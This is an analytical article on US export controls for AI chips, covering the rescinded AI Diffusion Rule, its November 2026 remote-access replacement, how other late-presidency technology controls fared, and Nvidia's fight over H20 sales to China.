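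Microsoft's position changed. In January its president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could meet the rule's security standards. On 27 February he asked the new administration to remove the quantity limits for Tier 2 countries but keep the security requirements. According to ABC News, he told a Senate hearing in May that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that "they couldn't necessarily count on us". Removing only the limits would have suited Microsoft well, because a large American cloud company could afford the security measures and would have been able to expand freely in places such as Poland and the UAE.

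Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule. In a statement on 30 April it asked for three adjustments:

- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres should be able to obtain more chips through agreements between governments.
- The allowance of about 1,700 chips without a licence should be smaller, because smugglers could combine many small orders.
- The government should spend more on enforcement.

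Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should concentrate on innovation and stop telling "tall tales". US and Chinese authorities had reported cases of chip smuggling, but airport cases are weak evidence of how many chips were reaching China. The caps were more relevant than customs searches to the larger question of whether companies were moving whole servers through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

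OpenAI's position was less clear. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that the government keep the three tiers but put more countries in the top one and use the system to promote American AI abroad. On 7 May the Commerce Department said it would replace the rule. At the Senate hearing the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was glad to see it go, but accepted that some limits would be necessary.

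These positions largely match the firms' commercial interests, though that does not make their arguments wrong. A chip maker loses sales under any cap. Oracle and Microsoft wanted to build in Tier 2 countries, while Anthropic mostly bought computing power in Tier 1 and competed with Chinese developers, so it lost little from limits elsewhere. The industry's apparent unity was mainly opposition to the caps, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted to keep some part of the framework.

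Foreign governments cared most about how the rule ranked countries. On 13 January two members of the European Commission said they were concerned about restrictions on selected EU countries and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers also protested their country's place in Tier 2. These objections gave the firms an argument that didn't depend on lost sales, which was that the rule had offended allies whose help Washington needed to enforce its controls on China.

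### How the new administration dropped it

The formal comment process had almost no effect on the decision. The comment period ended on 15 May, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Federal Register record from BIS (2025) shows 67 comments by the deadline, compared with more than 260 for the hacking-tools proposal a decade earlier. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed its comments on 15 April and began by accepting that export controls are an important tool for national security.

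BIS's stated reasons for rescinding the rule were close to the ones firms and allies had offered. BIS wrote in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". It also objected to the burden on companies and the diplomatic damage from treating dozens of countries as second-tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The European Commission welcomed the decision.

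Industry opposition can explain only part of the decision. In April 2025 the same administration had shown it would overrule Nvidia by blocking sales of its H20 chip to China, although the company had much to lose. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the press had linked the expected rescission to his trip. The rule's caps conflicted with a preliminary agreement, reported at the time, that would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Under ordinary licences, the rule allowed a Tier 2 country such as the UAE about 50,000 over three years. Authorised data centres could have added several hundred thousand more, but only under published terms that left a president less to bargain with.

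Gibson Dunn had predicted in January that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials, and it was partly right. On the day BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it issued guidance on diversion of chips to China, on Huawei's AI chips and on data centres that train models for Chinese companies. Mondaq explains that BIS warned in the last of these documents that such training could be a sign of a prohibited military use. The guidance described what BIS considered suspicious, but it did not create a general licence requirement for renting out computing power.

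### What would a disapproval by Congress have done?

Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act. BIS published it after the new Congress had convened, so members did not need the special procedure for rules from the previous session. Neither chamber voted on a disapproval resolution, and it is unclear how seriously members considered one. In April 2025, seven Republican senators instead asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule. Once BIS had stopped enforcing it, Congress had little reason to spend time on a resolution.

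A disapproval would have voided the entire rule and barred BIS from issuing one that was "substantially the same" without new legislation. That would almost certainly have prevented later administrations from setting worldwide country caps in TPP, and probably from imposing a similar control on model weights. The Act does not define "substantially the same", so it is unclear whether an agency could issue a new rule that borrows only part of a cancelled one.

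This could also have hurt the Trump administration. The AI Diffusion Rule had extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to the whole world, which made chips produced abroad with American technology subject to the EAR wherever they went. Nvidia's chips are made mainly in Taiwan, and without that extension, a shipment from there to Singapore could fall outside American rules altogether. BIS kept this part of the old rule in November 2026, when it started to require licences for Singapore. A disapproval would have removed it and left room for dispute over whether BIS could restore it.

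The firms won non-enforcement in 2025 and formal rescission in November 2026. But Congress did not ban a similar rule, so any later administration can bring back the country caps or the control on model weights with another interim final rule.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS had said it would formalise the rescission in a Federal Register notice, but that notice did not appear in 2025. In August 2026, CustomsMobile still carried the instructions for licence applications under the country allocations.

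Exporters had to decide how far to trust a press release that contradicted the published law. One industry official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) called this "a really scary place to be". She pointed out that BIS was also promising tougher penalties and had discussed giving itself more years to bring cases. A future administration could in principle have reviewed shipments from this period. It would have struggled to justify punishing companies that had followed BIS's announcement, but cautious legal departments could not rule out penalties.

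The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten some older controls as well as adding new ones. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed licences for advanced chips even when their offices were elsewhere. The January 2025 rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS said that it would not enforce the rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied only on 31 May 2026, more than a year later. It explained that non-enforcement covered only destination-based controls, in transactions that did not involve such companies.

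Meanwhile BIS had drafted a successor, which it sent to other departments early in 2026 and withdrew in March. According to press reports, the draft set stricter conditions for larger purchases. Small installations would have had a simplified process, while governments hosting the largest ones might have had to give security assurances or invest in American data centres. The draft apparently had no tiers of countries, but it would have kept broad American control over chip sales worldwide. It would also have made the administration's practice of negotiating individual deals a standing procedure.

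Remote access was the gap that eventually forced a decision. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore, and chip shipments to Southeast Asia rose far above the level expected from the region's own economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares BIS to a young lawyer who threw away a working toaster before buying another. "Working" is a little generous, since the old rule had never come into operation, but its control on model weights and its limits on data centres would have restricted some of this business from May 2025.

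Congress took up the issue before BIS did. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips through cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The Senate did not pass it. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American authorities were investigating over possible export violations. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed described its business as lawful. BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November, days after the resignation. Officials must have drafted most of it earlier, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

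### The rule of November 2026

The new interim final rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, another embargoed country or Macau. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips sent to about 40 other countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

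| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations needing a licence | The whole world, with an exception for 18 partners | About 45 countries |
| Limit on quantity | 790 million TPP per Tier 2 country for 2025–27, with separate limits for authorised data centres | None |
| Volume free of licensing | 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer | Up to 12 million TPP of access for companies from embargoed countries, if the destination needs no licence |
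| Usual review of applications | Approval up to the country's allocation, then denial | Case by case for the new controls |
| American operators abroad | Universal authorisation, with shares of 50%, 25% and 7% | Exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports monthly, but subject to the data-centre control |
| Renting out computing power | Restricted indirectly, through model weights and conditions on data centres | Restricted directly |
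| Model weights | Licence for unpublished models above 10^26 operations | No control |
| Chip design and manufacture | New exception for the manufacturing supply chain | Keeps that exception and tightens checks on who designed a chip |

Converting 12 million TPP into chips takes one division. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. Multiplying that advertised speed by the bit length gives the TPP:

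1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s, which total 11,984,824 TPP. One more would take the total to 12,000,656, above the limit. The usual figure of "about 750" is rounded. H100s normally come in servers of eight, so a data centre would cross the limit with its 95th server. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, 95 servers would draw about one megawatt before cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

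As chips improve, fewer of them are needed to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed the same limit. This also happened under the computer controls of the 1990s, and the government repeatedly raised those limits as ordinary computers reached them. BIS has not provided for automatic increases in the 12 million figure, so cloud companies will probably start asking for them soon.

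WilmerHale calls the 12 million TPP threshold notably low and points out that the old rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, but the two figures measure different things. The old rule's 26.9 million TPP was a yearly limit on what one buyer could receive for any permitted purpose, and companies from embargoed countries, including China, could not use it at all. The 12 million is the total that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, can make available to those companies, so a data centre with no such customers never reaches it, however many chips it has.

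Sellers must now find out who their customers' customers are. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The control also applies after delivery. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it did not import the chips itself. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

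### Is it a second Diffusion Rule?

Some lawyers see the new rule as a second version of the AI Diffusion Rule, as the title *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* suggests. Both rules apply worldwide, measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP), and make data centres part of the export-control system. All five newly restricted countries were in Tier 2 of the old rule. The paperwork may even be worse for some sellers now, because each must investigate its own customers, whereas under the old rule BIS would have vetted large operators once and published the list.

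Suppose a Polish company buys 5,000 B200s to serve Polish hospitals. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total 180 million TPP. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the sale would have needed a licence or an authorisation, and an ordinary licence would have used up 23% of Poland's three-year allocation. Under the new rule, the sale needs no licence, but the seller must check who will use the chips.

If a Malaysian company bought the same chips to rent to a Chinese developer, the old rule would also have counted them against the national allocation. BIS would have presumed approval while any allocation remained, unless it found a prohibited use. The sale now needs a licence both because of the destination and because the access is 15 times the threshold. By contrast, an American cloud company that installs the chips in Malaysia for local customers would have had to keep within the 7% share under the old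 rule, but now needs no licence if its supplier files monthly reports.

The new rule is therefore stricter on Chinese companies that rent chips and more lenient towards almost everyone else. The AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, make foreign data centres meet American security standards, and protect the weights of the best models from theft. None of those aims returned in November 2026. Calling the new rule a second Diffusion Rule is a fair warning to compliance departments, but it exaggerates how much of the first one came back.

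No single label fits the whole rule. The government *replaced* the part meant to keep computing power from China, after appearing for 18 months to have reversed it. It *reversed* the most visible provisions: the country caps, the data-centre authorisations and the control on model weights. It *entrenched* two technical provisions, the worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips, which gave BIS more jurisdiction, and an exception for companies in the manufacturing supply chain, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats as a major development in its own right.

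The replacement has weaknesses that could affect how long it lasts. Its legal authority is doubtful until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. BIS also maintains that a licence has been required since 2023 when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many had understood from the bureau's earlier advice that renting was lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. The data-centre control also applies only to exports, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips inside the United States.

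## What became of other technology controls issued late in a presidency?

Most of these controls survived. The table lists twelve controls, other than the AI Diffusion Rule, that outgoing administrations signed or published after an election and before a president of the other party took office. Only the oldest disappeared entirely. Dates are of publication in the Federal Register, except for the two presidential orders, from January 1981 and November 2020, which are dated by signature.

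| Date | Control | Position of firms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 1981 | Order on exports of hazardous substances | Chemical makers opposed it | Reversed in February 1981 |
| 19 January 2001 | Higher speed limit for computer exports | Computer makers wanted it | Entrenched: Bush raised the limit again |
| 12 November 2020 | Ban on investing in Chinese military companies | Two listed companies sued and won | Entrenched after Biden rewrote it; emergency renewed in November 2025 |
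| 22 December 2020 | Entity Listing of the chipmaker SMIC | Toolmakers opposed it | Diluted by licences, then entrenched |
| 23 December 2020 | List of military end users | Exporters had asked for a list | Entrenched; in force in November 2026 |
| 19 January 2021 | Rule on foreign technology supply chains | Business groups opposed it | Entrenched; final version in December 2024 |
| 15 November 2024 | Rule on outbound investment | Investors sought narrower terms | Entrenched: in statute since December 2025 |
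| 5 December 2024 | Controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools | Toolmakers feared losing sales to foreign rivals | Entrenched so far: kept through 2025 |
| 8 January 2025 | Limits on transfers of bulk personal data | Business groups wanted more time | Entrenched so far: all duties in effect since October 2025 |
| 16 January 2025 | Due diligence by chip foundries | Chipmakers criticised it | Entrenched: tightened in November 2026 |
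| 16 January 2025 | Ban on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles | Carmakers accepted the aim but wanted more time | Entrenched so far: first bans apply from model year 2027 |
| 16 January 2025 | Controls on biotechnology equipment | Little public opposition | Entrenched so far: kept through 2025 |

Only half of these are strictly BIS export controls. The others restrict investment, imports, data or hazardous goods, and several came from the White House, the Treasury or the Justice Department. They are included because a new president had to decide whether to keep each one, and could usually undo it without Congress. The outbound-investment rule barely qualifies as late, because the Treasury issued it on 28 October 2024, before the election, although the Federal Register published it ten days after the election.

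### Carter's order and Clinton's threshold

Five days before he left office, President Carter signed an order on exporting products that the United States had banned or severely restricted at home, such as certain pesticides. The order provided for warning importing governments and for licensing exports of a few extremely hazardous substances. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress had called for special emphasis on controlling these exports, partly because they could damage the country's reputation (U.S. Code, 2014).

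President Reagan revoked Carter's order on 17 February 1981, 33 days after Carter signed it. His only stated reason, in *Executive Order 12290* (Reagan, 1981), was to carry out the 1979 Act with "the minimum regulatory burden". Congress's finding stayed in the law for decades, but it did not require a president to control any particular product. Exporters had barely had time to change anything before the revocation, and no agency had built a programme for Reagan to dismantle.

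Clinton's late rule, by contrast, loosened a control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) was published on the last full day of his presidency and took effect immediately. It raised the limit for computers going to Tier 3 countries, which included China and Russia, from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, the measure of computer speed used at the time. It also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, which freed computer exports to most of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia from licensing. Computer makers had complained about the cost of the Tier 2 controls just weeks earlier.

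Clinton's officials said they would have liked to remove most controls on computer hardware but that the next administration needed time to consider it, according to Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. President Bush's team reviewed the policy. Colin Powell, the incoming Secretary of State, had already told senators that fast computers were available all over the world and that other countries would sell them if America didn't.

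A year later Bush raised the Tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The White House's *President Changes Export Controls on Computers* (2002) justified the increase much as Clinton had justified his, by the speed of ordinary machines. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) shows that the Commerce Department was still copying Clinton's limit of 85,000 into other parts of the regulations that March. A late rule that removes a burden has an advantage because the companies it affects want to keep it. If Bush had restored the limit Clinton had replaced, he would also have had to explain why common servers needed licences again.

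### SMIC, military end users and foreign technology

The Trump administration issued several controls on China after losing the November 2020 election. One rule added 77 organisations and individuals to the Entity List, including the drone maker DJI and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry.

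SMIC got easier terms than most of the others. BIS set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, then close to the leading edge. It reviewed everything else case by case. Most chipmaking tools can serve several generations of chips, so a seller could often argue that a machine was not uniquely required for the advanced ones. Two leading Republicans in Congress complained about this wording within days. Zhang (2020) reported in *SMIC’s Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses* that SMIC expected the harm to fall on its most advanced work.

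The licensing figures support the critics. Records that Congress released in 2021 show that the government approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth almost $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. It granted more than nine in ten of the applications it decided. As with Huawei, that figure was a ceiling on sales, not the amount sold. By 2022 SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips, probably with tools bought before and after the listing. The licences thus weakened the listing for its first two years. In October 2022 the Biden administration reinforced it by requiring licences for tools going to any Chinese factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below.

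The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addition of ‘Military End User’ (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) a day after the SMIC listing. Exporters already needed licences to send certain goods to military users in China and Russia, and since June 2020 that category had included many civilian companies that supported a military. Exporters had to work out for themselves which customers qualified. The new list named 57 Chinese and 45 Russian organisations, and BIS described it as partly a response to requests from the public, according to Visual Compliance's *Addition of Military End User (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020). The list was not exhaustive, so exporters still had to check customers who were not on it.

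The Biden administration kept the list, and it remains in effect, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The Affiliates Rule would widen the list's reach but is still suspended. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Biden administration moved the Russian entities on the list to the stricter Entity List.

The most contested rule in this group appeared on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden's inauguration. It let the Commerce Secretary block or undo purchases of information and communications technology from companies linked to China, Russia and four other governments classed as adversaries. The department estimated that compliance could cost between about $235 million and $20 billion a year, which suggests nobody knew how many purchases the rule might affect. Business groups objected that it gave officials almost unlimited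 power over ordinary commerce.

Biden let the rule take effect in March 2021 anyway. The department made little visible use of it for three years, then used it in June 2024 to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The rule was also the legal basis for the connected-vehicle ban that Biden's administration issued in January 2025, shortly before he left office.

### How Xiaomi won in court

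In November 2020 President Trump banned Americans from buying shares in companies that the Defense Department named as "Communist Chinese military companies". The department had named 35 companies by the end of the year. On 14 January 2021 it added nine more, including Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest maker of smartphones. Xiaomi sued two weeks later.

The Department of Defense's case against Xiaomi depended on a two-page memorandum. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the department relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the company was investing heavily in 5G and AI, and its chief executive, Lei Jun, had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

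Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation on 12 March, three days before the trading ban on Xiaomi was due to begin. He expected the company to win on three grounds:

- The memorandum did not explain its conclusion. It misquoted the legal test, stated the two facts and then declared that Xiaomi met the criteria.
- Xiaomi did not meet the test. The law covered companies owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry. The government argued that a common purpose could amount to affiliation. The judge held that the word required effective control or common ownership, and pointed out that the Defense Department's own regulations defined it in a similar way.
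- The evidence was too thin. Xiaomi's competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, among them the heads of companies making infant formula and chilli sauce.

Xiaomi also had to show harm that money could not repair later. Its market value had fallen by about $10 billion, customers had cancelled plans, and a third of the financing it raised in 2020 had come from American capital markets.

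The timing of the designation also hurt the government's case. The judge doubted that serious security interests were at stake, partly because officials had left the power unused for almost twenty years "until a flurry of designations" at the end of Trump's term. That description is a little unfair, since the first twenty names dated from June 2020. But the judge's reasoning shows that a court may discount a claim of urgency because the government acted late, at least where the evidence is already poor.

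The new administration did not appeal. In May, the Defense Department agreed to drop Xiaomi's designation, a week after the Chinese mapping firm Luokung won a similar ruling, according to Thompson Hine's *DOD Agrees to Drop Chinese Company from CCMC List* (2021). Willkie's *OFAC publishes frequently asked question regarding Xiaomi Corporation* (2021) records that the court vacated the designation on 25 May. Jin's *U.S. Removes Xiaomi from List of Banned Chinese Companies* (2021) reports that the index publisher FTSE Russell said it would restore both companies to its indexes.

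Most companies that fight export controls cannot bring the kind of challenge Xiaomi brought. The Administrative Procedure Act applied to the Defense Department's list, so a judge could ask for reasons and evidence. Congress has exempted BIS's decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review, so SMIC could not have used the same arguments against its place on the Entity List.

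### How Biden rewrote the investment ban

After the two defeats, Biden chose to repair the ban rather than drop it, and he signed a new order on 3 June 2021. The order kept the emergency that Trump had declared but replaced the operative sections of Trump's order, as Thompson Hine's *Biden Administration Expands Chinese Military Industrial Company Sanctions* (2021) explains. The new list had 59 companies, and investors had until June 2022 to sell their holdings.

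Biden's order changed who kept the list and what they had to prove. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Treasury List Supersedes DOD Communist Chinese Military Companies List* (2021), the list moved from the Defense Department to the Treasury, which has long experience of defending sanctions in court. *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Investments in 59 Chinese Companies* (2021) explains that a company could now be listed if it operated, or had operated, in China's defence or surveillance technology sector. Surveillance technology was a new ground for listing. Officials no longer had to show affiliation with the military, the point on which the Xiaomi designation had failed. Morrison Foerster's *Biden Issues Executive Order to Reset and Expand Sanctions* concludes that the order continued in the direction Trump had set.

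The ban is better classed as entrenched than as replaced, because it still rests on the original emergency and the basic prohibition never lapsed. After returning to office, Trump extended that emergency for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2025).

Congress meanwhile created a second list. The defence act for 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, required the Defense Department to name Chinese military companies under a wider definition that includes contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military industries. This list does not ban investment, but newer laws impose other penalties on the companies it names, such as limits on government purchasing. The list grew from 47 names to 188 by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). Mondaq's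 *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* reports that the additions that month included Alibaba and Baidu. Trump's officials had considered banning investment in both companies in January 2021 but decided against it.

Xiaomi's victory removed only that company, and from only one list, and the government responded by improving its drafting. Companies have had less success against the wider definition. In 2025 the court that had ruled for Xiaomi rejected challenges by DJI and by Hesai, a maker of laser sensors.

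### The late controls of 2024 and 2025

The Biden administration issued more controls in its last weeks than Trump's had in its own, and most were less improvised. The data and vehicle rules had each gone through two rounds of public comment in 2024.

The outbound-investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bars Americans from some investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, and requires them to report others to the Treasury. One of its tests for AI prohibits investment in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or more than 10^24 if the model is trained mainly on biological sequence data. Congressional leaders put a statutory version into a spending bill in December 2024, but it was dropped after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the whole bill. Trump's officials then kept the rule and talked of widening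 it. The defence act of December 2025 gave the rule a statutory basis, added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and extended it to countries such as Russia and Iran. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply in the meantime.

BIS's rule of December 2024 restricted high-bandwidth memory (the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS extended the controls to some tools made abroad but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, home to the main foreign toolmakers. The exemption did not resolve American toolmakers' long-standing complaint that such controls could hand their Chinese customers to foreign rivals. According to press reports, Chinese negotiators asked for relief from the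 memory control in August 2025, but it stayed in place. The control covers only memory sold separately, so it would not stop China from getting high-bandwidth memory inside the H200 chips that BIS began to consider for export there in January 2026.

BIS issued the foundry rule after analysts found in 2024 that a Huawei AI product contained a processor made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. Under the rule, foundries must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can rebut the presumption if a designer that BIS trusts placed the order, or if a trusted packaging company attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A typical phone processor has fewer than that, while a large AI chip such as the H100 has 80 billion. Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025.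 The Semiconductor Industry Association criticised the rule. In April 2026 BIS postponed a deadline for designers seeking approval, but that November it made the checks stricter.

The Justice Department's data rule limits the sale or transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. It covers genomic data on more than 100 people, for example, and health or financial data on more than 10,000. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, 78 days into Trump's term. Three days later the department said that for 90 days it would not prioritise civil enforcement against companies trying in good faith to comply. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar-looking pause a month later, but the data rule's pause ended on schedule, and its audit and reporting duties took effect in October.

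The vehicle rule bans cars whose communication systems or self-driving software come from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. American carmakers asked for longer deadlines, especially for hardware, but the rule also shields them from cheap Chinese competitors. The main political risk to the rule is the president, who said in January 2026 that he would welcome Chinese carmakers building plants in America.

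The biotechnology rule, published the same day, restricts advanced instruments for analysing cells and proteins. BIS was concerned that these instruments produce the detailed biological data needed to train AI models for designing organisms or molecules. Exporters had two months to comply, and the new administration let the deadline pass without changing it.

### What separates the survivors?

BIS published the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule a day apart. Both concerned AI chips, and the same trade association criticised both. Trump's officials kept the foundry rule but refused to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The late date, the agency and the technology therefore cannot explain the difference. The rules' targets might explain it, since the foundry rule focused on chips reaching China and did not limit what friendly governments could buy.

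The other cases fit that explanation fairly well. The table and the AI Diffusion Rule together include twelve late restrictions, leaving out Clinton's loosening. Ten were directed mainly at China or a short list of adversaries, and all ten survived in some form. The two with worldwide scope, Carter's order and the AI Diffusion Rule, lost most of their content. If two of the twelve had been picked at random to lose most of their content, the chance of picking those two would be one in 66. The pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the cases are not independent. Seven of the twelve came from the same administration within about two months, and the same successor decided whether to keep them.

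Controls can survive a change of president without an early compliance deadline. The data rule and the 2021 supply-chain rule survived although both took effect about two months or more into a new presidency, and the vehicle rule survived although its first bans were more than a year away. The foundry rule bound companies eleven days after the inauguration, while the AI Diffusion Rule gave them almost four months, which could explain why only the foundry rule survived. An early deadline probably helps a control that the new administration is unsure about, but makes little difference to one it wants.

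Bipartisan support for a rule is hard to separate from whether the rule targeted China, because in this period the two parties agreed on little else in technology policy. The Senate voted 91 to 6 in 2023 to require reporting of outbound investments, long before the Treasury finished its rule on them. A president inheriting that rule had little to gain by dropping it. No comparable vote supported the AI Diffusion Rule, and seven Republican senators asked for its withdrawal.

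Even broad opposition from firms did not decide whether a control survived. Business groups were at least as united against the 2021 supply-chain rule as against the AI Diffusion Rule, on which Anthropic disagreed with other firms. The effect of their pressure is clearer in the terms of the controls, such as the generous licensing for SMIC's suppliers and the later deadline for vehicle hardware. Firms may also have had some influence because new officials already shared their view. Reagan, for example, had campaigned against regulation in general before he issued his order of February 1981.

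### What the choice of cases leaves out

Historians and lawyers remember these controls because they were important or controversial, so another choice of cases could weaken the pattern. On 5 January 2021, Trump signed an order against eight Chinese apps, including Alipay and WeChat Pay. Biden revoked it that June and told the Commerce Department to review foreign apps case by case. Because the order targeted China but was soon revoked, including it breaks the clean division between Chinese and worldwide targets, though its aim returned in another form.

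The table also includes no controls from the 2009 and 2017 transitions, although BIS issued late rules during both. One rule, dated 19 January 2017, required exporters to obtain proof that a shipment to Hong Kong complied with Hong Kong's own import rules. The first Trump administration let it take effect that April, and few people noticed. A full search of the Federal Register would find many such rules and would probably raise the survival rate, but it would provide little evidence about what happens to controls that a new president has reason to dislike.

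Counting only finished rules also excludes late proposals that the outgoing administration ran out of time to complete. In January 2025, for example, the Commerce Department asked for comments on restricting Chinese drones. It withdrew the plan a year later, after the Federal Communications Commission had already acted against new foreign models.

The surviving controls from 2020 and 2021 have also been tested more than those from 2024 and 2025, having lasted through two changes of party in the presidency rather than one. The current president has already suspended one of his own controls, the Affiliates Rule, as part of a truce with China, and he could offer other controls as concessions in the next round of talks.

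## How did chipmakers win access to China in 2025 and lose ground in 2026?

Nvidia and AMD persuaded President Trump to let them sell AI chips to China again in 2025. BIS carried out his decisions by granting licences and left the underlying controls in place. The companies earned much less from this access than they had hoped, because the Chinese government held back most purchases. By late 2026 both parties in Congress wanted to write stricter limits into law, and Congress was close to *entrenching* part of the 2022 and 2023 chip controls that the administration had *diluted*.

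### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the TPP threshold for a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence anyway, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Officials said they worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

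TPP did not measure everything that made the H20 valuable. The chip calculates far more slowly than the H100, but it moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second in and out of its memory, compared with the H100's 3,350. When a trained model answers questions, a chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them.

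The requirement was expensive because Nvidia had made the H20 mainly for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere. Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy, somewhat less than its first estimate of $5.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. For the following quarter, it forecast total revenue of $45 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales.

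Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could not weaken the chip any further. He also told investors in May that American officials had based the policy on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, which he called "clearly wrong" (*Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls*).

The administration changed course in July. Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to talks with China over rare-earth magnets. The government began reviewing applications late that month, and some Chinese customers received licences in August, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). BIS could keep the promise by approving applications, without amending any published rule, because it had imposed the licence requirement on Nvidia directly.

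### A share of the revenue

In August President Trump made the licences conditional on Nvidia giving the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD doing the same for a similar chip, the MI308. He said he had first asked for 20%.

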